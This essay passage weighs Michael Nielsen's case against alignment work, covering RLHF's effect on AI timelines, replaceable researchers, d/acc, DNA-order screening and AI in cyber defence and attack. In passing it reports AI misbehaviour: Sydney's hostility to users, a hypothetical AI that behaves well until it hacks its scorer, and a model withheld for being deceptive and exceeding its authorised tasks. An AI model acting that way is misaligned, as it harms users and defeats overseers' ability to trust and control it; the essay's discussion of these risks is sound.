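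Others in the discussion tried to settle the matter by comparing two of OpenAI's earlier models, one trained with supervised fine-tuning and the next with RLHF. One person who had used them most days for a year thought the larger improvement came before RLHF. Another found the older model's dialogue unimpressive and thought ChatGPT was much better from its first day. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, so neither impression isolates the effect of RLHF.

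A few weeks later Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing, known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostility towards its users. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF. If so, Habryka thought, it was a natural experiment, and he called the result "economically unviable". A sceptic answered that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since older models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves as Sydney did. Too little is known about how Microsoft built Sydney to settle the question. But one participant suggested that RLHF might do more to prevent a model's bad answers than to improve its good ones. Companies decide whether to release a model largely by its worst behaviour, so this would support Nielsen's point about Tay even if Christiano is right about the average answer.

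Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka put total AI investment for 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, so his figure of $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano said he was probably happy to agree. He guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought forward artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was going more directly towards general intelligence and had drawn more companies into the race.

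Nielsen admired the integrity of Christiano's post but thought Christiano was "only partially facing up" to how much his work would hasten ASI. Christiano added his guess of a few days much later, because readers, including Habryka and Nielsen, had interpreted the post so differently. The addition didn't persuade Nielsen, who in 2026 still called the post "thoughtful but unconvincing". Nielsen has not offered his own estimate, which makes their disagreement hard to judge.

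### How much a speed-up might cost

A simple calculation shows why the size of the speed-up matters. The numbers are an illustration and not an estimate of the real risk. Suppose that each extra year of preparation lowers the chance of catastrophe by *r* percentage points. An alignment project lowers the chance directly by *d* points but brings ASI forward by *t* years. The project then does net harm if *r* × *t* is greater than *d*. With *r* set at 1, different speed-ups have these costs:

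| Speed-up | Cost in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Three days (about what Christiano guessed for his own work) | 0.008 |
| One to four weeks (Christiano's guess for the release of ChatGPT) | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Eight to 16 weeks (Habryka's guess for ChatGPT) | 0.15 to 0.31 |
| Six months (hypothetical) | 0.5 |

If Christiano is right about his own work, it needed to remove only about a hundredth of a percentage point of risk to be worthwhile. A project that brought the danger six months closer would have to remove half a percentage point, which is a lot for one project. People who agree about everything except *t* can therefore disagree about whether the work was worthwhile.

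Some LessWrong readers of Nielsen's essay would set *t* low for a different reason. One describes a "no-brakes race" between companies in America and China, in which alignment research is the only organised effort to make the outcome good for humans. If companies are going to race whatever alignment researchers do, the researchers add little to the race's speed. But Nielsen and Habryka both think ChatGPT was one of the causes of the race.

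*r* is just as uncertain, and it depends on what people do with the time. An extra year helps a lot if governments spend it building institutions, but very little if they ignore the problem. This is a problem for Nielsen's argument that non-market safety is badly neglected, because the more neglected it is, the less society gains from a delay unless something else changes.

Christiano expects most of the effective safety work to come when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, so a year gained long before then would help less than one gained at that stage. He also argues that if RLHF had been held back, people would have kept underestimating AI and investment would have grown more slowly, but awareness and investment would both have caught up abruptly later. He thinks these effects cancel most of the benefit of going slower.

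Christiano's argument ought to worry Nielsen, whose case depends on institutions failing to cope with sudden jumps. In Christiano's account, the jump comes because people haven't seen what AI can do. But Nielsen has a similar fear about alignment, that polite, well-behaved models may show people only AI's pleasant side while dangerous capabilities build up unnoticed, so that institutions respond late. Which is worse probably depends on how much the public and governments learn about a model by using it. They learned from ChatGPT that AI was useful and advancing quickly, but ordinary use doesn't reveal whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen.

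Christiano also made a concession that weakens his defence. He had expected the more advanced methods that build on RLHF, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, to start working on fairly small models, but they needed models roughly 100 times larger. Researchers could therefore have worked on other approaches in the meantime and waited for somebody else to develop RLHF. If so, the early start achieved less than he had hoped, and *d* was smaller too. He also thinks critics would have a better case against safety-minded researchers if they objected that some of them helped to train language models in the first place.

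### Researchers whom companies could replace

Nielsen advises against alignment work because, he claims, the world is "always well-supplied with people willing to do what capital wants", so one more researcher does little to improve safety. But for the same reason, one more researcher also does little to speed up the danger, so it is hard to say that taking the job makes extinction more likely.

In the calculation above, suppose that others would have done 90 per cent of a project anyway. The person who does it is then responsible for a tenth of *d* and a tenth of *t*. That tenth is beneficial or harmful according to whether the whole project was, so being easy to replace makes a person's effect smaller without turning good into harm. If others would have done 100 per cent of the project, the researcher has no effect.

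A participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* put a version of this argument to Christiano as a dilemma. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work was neutral, and if not, it was harmful because it advanced capabilities. Christiano replied that in most of science, the main effect of any work is to get a result sooner, so work can matter even when someone else would eventually have done it. If nobody else would have done it, he wrote, the harm still has to be weighed against the benefit. Both replies seem right, but the first also implies that speeding up capabilities matters even if others would eventually have developed them, and Nielsen's argument depends on that.

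Nielsen could say that his charge is about the whole group, since thousands of engineers together make AI products that people trust, even if no single engineer makes much difference. He describes a feedback loop in which alignment staff speed up the adoption of AI, and the growing companies then train more such staff, who learn to see loss of control as the main threat. This is a reasonable claim about a profession, but a much weaker one about what particular people at OpenAI and Anthropic have done, unless they were early or unusually good, like Christiano. The safety work of those exceptional people would also have been the hardest to replace.

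The career advice still holds, because it doesn't depend on alignment work being harmful. If somebody else will do a job anyway, a person who wants to reduce the risk should look for work that would otherwise go undone.

### Alignment research that companies neglect

Some of that undone work may itself be alignment research. Nielsen allows for this when he says that the market "mostly" supplies alignment, but he doesn't name the exceptions. His account of markets suggests that companies will fund research on faults that customers notice and can trace to the product. They have less reason to fund research on faults that stay hidden until a much more capable model exists, or that mainly threaten people who aren't customers, even though this alignment work is in the public interest.

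Christiano himself warns against treating all progress on RLHF as progress on alignment, and he lists the research he finds most promising. Some of it has an obvious commercial use. A company can sell a model that gives correct answers where human experts can't easily check them, so it will probably pay for research on that. It has less to gain from another of his suggestions, building small, controlled examples of the failures that could one day be catastrophic. For instance, researchers might train a weak AI under a weak overseer and see whether it behaves well until it can overpower the overseer. He thinks such an example would be extremely compelling to most machine-learning researchers, but it might just be bad publicity for the company that produced it.

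Even this research could speed up AI. One critic in the discussion imagined two researchers, Alice and Bob, who want a realistic example of an AI that turns on its overseer. To make the test harder, they reward the AI for exploring its surroundings as well as for doing its task. It behaves well for a long time, then suddenly hacks the system that scores it. The experiment gives them their example, but it also shows them how to make an AI more capable. Christiano answers that most such experiments use weak systems and add little risk, and that the alternative is to build dangerous systems without checking how they might fail. Public-interest research therefore also has a *t*, though probably a smaller one than that of research that goes straight into a product.

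Independent testing is another likely gap. Nielsen complains that companies either evaluate their own models or rely on outsiders who have limited access and want to stay on good terms with the companies. This is one reason he "somewhat reluctantly" supports openly available frontier models, which anybody can attack and examine. He also argues that people can easily strip the safeguards from such models, which makes his reluctance understandable.

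In the autumn of 2026, alignment work slowed a product down. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

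## What Nielsen would have people work on instead

Nielsen would like more people to work outside AI companies, even though an alignment team inside one can delay a release. In the essay's June 2025 postscript, he suggests choosing work by asking whether it makes AI companies "more central and powerful" or builds up abilities across the rest of society, especially in governance and defence. He believes one more person will nearly always do more good in the rest of society. His rule of thumb is to work on non-market safety and, as far as possible, avoid work that meets market demand.

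The work he has in mind includes governance, new institutions for controlling technology, defensive technology, and attempts to pause or slow AI. He includes open source "tentatively and with low confidence" because it spreads power, though mainly to people with technical skills. Naam (2026) is more confident, and argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* that concentrated power is the greatest risk and that defending critical infrastructure requires broad access to AI. Nielsen also fears concentrated power, but his low confidence in open source seems right because people can easily remove an open model's guardrails.

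One governance idea Nielsen has explored is a danger tax, which would make AI companies pay for harm to third parties. The rate would be hard to set. He points out that the US government's estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide was roughly $50 under Obama, less than $10 under Trump and over $200 under Biden. Carbon is at least easy to measure, whereas a model may have dangerous abilities that nobody knows about. He suggests starting with narrower taxes, such as one on security vulnerabilities.

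### Three programmes for speeding up safety

Nielsen's April talk recommends three programmes without defining them. The oldest is differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002. It means slowing the implementation of dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. The order of arrival is what matters, so a vaccine should come before the weapon it protects against.

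It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. Bostrom's 2002 list included surveillance and even superintelligence, which he hoped would help people build defences against self-replicating nanomachines. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives other examples, such as a missile shield, which looks defensive but may make a country that has one more willing to strike first. He worries that funders who get this wrong could create more problems than they solve.

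Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, created the programme called d/acc, which stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) explains each part by describing what would go wrong without it. Without the emphasis on defence, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a protector who takes over permanently. Without decentralisation, the people in charge may be the danger. Without acceleration, society loses the benefits of growth, and whoever cheats gets ahead.

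Coceleration is Nielsen's term for developing safety and capabilities together, as long as safety stays sufficiently well supplied. He describes it as a verb form of differential technological development, but it puts more weight on whether there is enough safety for the next increase in power. Bostrom, Buterin and Nielsen differ most clearly over cases such as a worldwide monitoring network run by one government. The network could count as progress under Bostrom's definition if it prevented disasters. Buterin would object to one government controlling it. Nielsen would want to know whether its design could limit those who controlled it, and whether it provided enough safety for coming increases in power.

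Buterin admits that his first d/acc essay, in 2023, had no specific plan for slowing anything down. The criticism he found most compelling was that general AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, which is too soon to build all these defences. He would start with legal liability. If that weren't enough, he would want the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval every week, and the approval would cover every chip or none. This is surprisingly centralised for a decentralised programme, since any one of the three bodies could turn off most of the world's AI. But unlike better vaccines and air filters, it addresses the criticism that there is too little time.

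### The fire code

Nielsen uses fire to show what it costs to defend a whole society against something that anybody can start. He cites a National Fire Protection Association estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014, about five times the $55 billion it lost to fire. Together, the spending and losses came to about 1.9 per cent of GDP. (In 2026 he wrote that the country spent more than $300 billion on fire safety, a figure that seems to include the losses.) His point is that society made buildings safe instead of putting guardrails on matches. Most people barely notice the spending because much of it goes into the buildings themselves.

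Buterin imagines something similar for disease. In his story, set in 2042, buildings filter their air and people carry testers that can detect a new virus from a single breath. A pandemic dies out in two months because about 60 per cent of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Nielsen suggests that society might be able to afford to secure its buildings if biological disasters became bad enough. He repeats an observation, which he attributes to Carl Shulman, that high-containment laboratory space costs within a small multiple of what San Francisco property costs per square foot, with both very roughly $1,000.

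The fire analogy is weaker on timing and scale. People developed fire defences over millennia, and they could learn from each fire because most fires stay local. A pathogen spreads from person to person, and the first bad one might leave nobody to learn from it. Fire also hasn't become more powerful, whereas Nielsen expects ASI to keep finding new dangers.

Society did make matches and lighters safer, as well as their surroundings. Safety matches light only on a special surface, and manufacturers make lighters that small children can't easily use. This is an argument for doing alignment as well as everything else, though Nielsen can still reply that work on the surroundings needs more people now.

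### Alignment as a continuing task

In *Which Future?*, Nielsen applies this thinking to the word "alignment" and says the real problem is how a civilization can systematically supply enough safety to flourish and defend itself while keeping humane values. Nobody can solve this permanently, because each new technology raises it again. Even if ASIs wiped out humanity, they would have to worry about more powerful successors of their own.

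In an earlier version, from January 2024, he wanted a liberal society to "strongly" prioritise differential technological development. He considered "absolutely" but feared it would lead to a culture so cautious that it harmed itself. He also tried a version about keeping risks manageable, which he called "interestingly vacuous". The 2026 version is similar, since hardly anyone opposes enough safety or humane values. But in practice it does mean that a company can't call the problem solved just because its model behaves well.

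### Surveillance that limits the watchers

Humane values are most at risk when safety depends on surveillance. Nielsen notes that surveillance has been important in preventing fires, plane crashes, epidemics and the spread of nuclear weapons, but it also gives the people who do it power over everyone else. He wants systems to limit that power by design, because relying on trusted authorities is "a recipe for authoritarianism".

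Nielsen's best-developed example is the screening of DNA orders. Laboratories can send a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it back. When he described the system in 2024, members of one industry consortium made roughly 80 per cent of this DNA. They had voluntarily agreed to check their customers and compare each order with a database of regulated pathogens. They also kept records for at least eight years and didn't have to encrypt them, so a hacker could learn what their customers were working on.

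A collaboration called SecureDNA has built a prototype that uses cryptography to reduce this risk. Nielsen describes three ideas, some of which the prototype includes:

- The screening service checks an encrypted form of the sequence, so it never learns what the customer ordered.
- The list of dangerous sequences stays secret, even while trusted experts update it, so that attackers can't use it as a source of ideas.
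- The company keeps an encrypted record. If a new pathogen appears, an independent authority can supply a key, much like a search warrant, to find out whether somebody ordered it.

This would protect customers' secrets quite well, but somebody would still have to choose what goes on the list and look after the key. Outsiders can't easily check a secret list for abuses, and insiders can be dangerous too. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence researcher who had helped investigate them.

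DNA is also a fairly easy case, because the order goes through a company that can refuse it. Somebody who runs an AI model at home doesn't need anyone's approval, and detecting misuse there would require far more intrusive monitoring. In a blog post about *Which Future?*, Nottingham welcomed its "refreshing realism about the benefits of surveillance". Nielsen is less comfortable with surveillance. He calls it an idea of last resort and says nobody yet understands how to make it both effective and reliably humane.

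### Four possible jobs

Suppose an engineer has four job offers. The first, improving RLHF at an AI company, clearly fails Nielsen's test, because it makes the company's product better and the company will pay somebody to do it anyway. The second is DNA-synthesis screening. It clearly passes, since it protects everyone, including people who never buy DNA, and doesn't make AI companies more powerful.

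The third job, evaluating models independently, passes if the evaluator can publish bad results and doesn't rely on the company's goodwill. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute is in a better position than a contractor the company can replace. Even so, a favourable evaluation may help sell the model. Nottingham would go further and have third parties inspect the laboratories that build ASI.

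The last job is to secure open-source software using a company's model, and the test gives no clear answer for it. Volunteers write much of this software and give it away, so the businesses that depend on it have little reason to pay for its security. That makes the work non-market safety. But the engineer also becomes a customer of the AI company, shows off its product and may come to depend on it. Nielsen says he struggles with this "even day to day". As AI supplies more of the world's ingenuity, he expects defensive work to tie people more closely to the AI companies, and he asks readers for a way to avoid this.

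### Attack and defence in software

Anthropic has done this kind of work. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes its project with Theorem, in which Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after having to fix bugs. Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4, but the new proofs cover only particular properties. For example, one shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

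A computer can check these proofs without Claude, so users keep the protection even if they never deal with Anthropic again. This suggests a refinement to Nielsen's test: defensive work strengthens a company less if the result still works without that company. A monitoring service that needs Claude every day would do worse by this standard. The company still gains money and prestige in both cases.

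Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, fits Nielsen's worry better, because a private company chose which defenders got early access. Epoch AI found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If that is right, keeping the model from attackers may have mattered more than giving it to defenders.

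In October 2026, security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, before attackers did. Emergency fixes came out on 21 October (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*). But word of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, December 2026). Five days after the fixes, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass attacks (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). AI helped to find the flaws, but people still had to keep them secret and install the fixes.

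Attackers are improving quickly as well. In April 2026 a model beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reports that by December two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest one, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute had switched off the safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore can't show whether attackers or defenders would win in practice, but it does show that hardening a network and leaving it unattended is no longer enough.

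These cases support Nielsen's claim that defence doesn't automatically keep up with attack. They also show that defence can keep up, at least in software, where one fix or proof protects every copy that people install. Buterin suggests giving people a financial reason to install secure software by holding the owners of hacked equipment liable if an AI uses it to cause a catastrophe.

### Objections to the programme

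The LessWrong reader who described a "no-brakes race" had trouble working out what Nielsen advocates, and had to follow his links to find definitions of the three programmes. Nottingham complains that *Which Future?* doesn't set out a range of futures to choose from. Nielsen largely concedes the point. Asked what people should do instead of alignment, he answers "I wish I knew", and in 2026 he says that nobody is near having a convincing grand programme. His test is still useful for choosing between jobs, but a government can't use it to work out what to do first, or how much would be enough.

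He also admits that the work often brings less money and prestige than building AI, and that he can't see a complete path to success. But he argues that disasters could suddenly make unrealistic ideas realistic, so people should have such ideas ready. He mentions Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project and later co-founded the Pugwash conferences, which helped bring about nuclear treaties. Rotblat's example is encouraging, but those conferences came after Hiroshima had shown everyone what the weapons could do, and with ASI there might not be a warning that people could survive.

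Nielsen has made financial sacrifices himself, but he knows that a programme that depends on sacrifice will always be short of people. He wants a society in which people who pursue their own success also serve everyone else. In 2024 he thought taking his neural networks textbook offline would be "short-sighted and reflexive", but he has since done it, according to the blogger nescio13's *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (2026).

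Chris Leong is right to object that such defences only buy time, but time can be valuable. Buterin thinks a year in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency. Nielsen would add that no defence is final, since a civilization has to keep solving the problem. But it can't keep solving the problem if the first failure is fatal, so his programme relies on a pause or slowdown more than you would guess from his long list of alternatives.

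Others expect institutions to adapt as they always have, and Nielsen respects this objection most. He writes that people in 5000 BCE would have expected ruin if you had told them that individuals would one day have 1,000 times as much destructive power, but people instead developed the rule of law and democracy. Yet people had to work to make institutions adapt. Governments and campaigners, for example, had to negotiate the treaty that saved the ozone layer. It helped that DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals responsible, supported the change and had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier. If institutions do adapt as the optimists expect, it will be partly because people do the work Nielsen recommends.

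### Money and law in 2025 and 2026

Some of that work now has official backing. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. But the companies' commitments are voluntary, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

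The European Union has gone further on one narrow problem by banning AI apps that create fake nude images. The ban took effect on 2 December, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The same amendment to the AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). This is roughly what Nielsen would predict, since the harm from nudification apps is immediate and obvious.

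In September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence, but it has not become law. American voters may slow AI down for other reasons. In November they sided against data centres in almost all of 41 local ballot measures, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents mostly talked about electricity bills, water and pollution.

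Private money for defence had started to arrive earlier. In 2024, 80,000 Hours reported that the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First had launched a programme for defensive technology, inspired by Buterin's first essay. Much more money for building up the rest of society may soon come from the AI industry, a source that Nielsen would find awkward. In an interview that nescio13 quotes, the philosopher William MacAskill says he expects Anthropic's stock-market listing to bring "a huge unlock of charitable money" over the following year.
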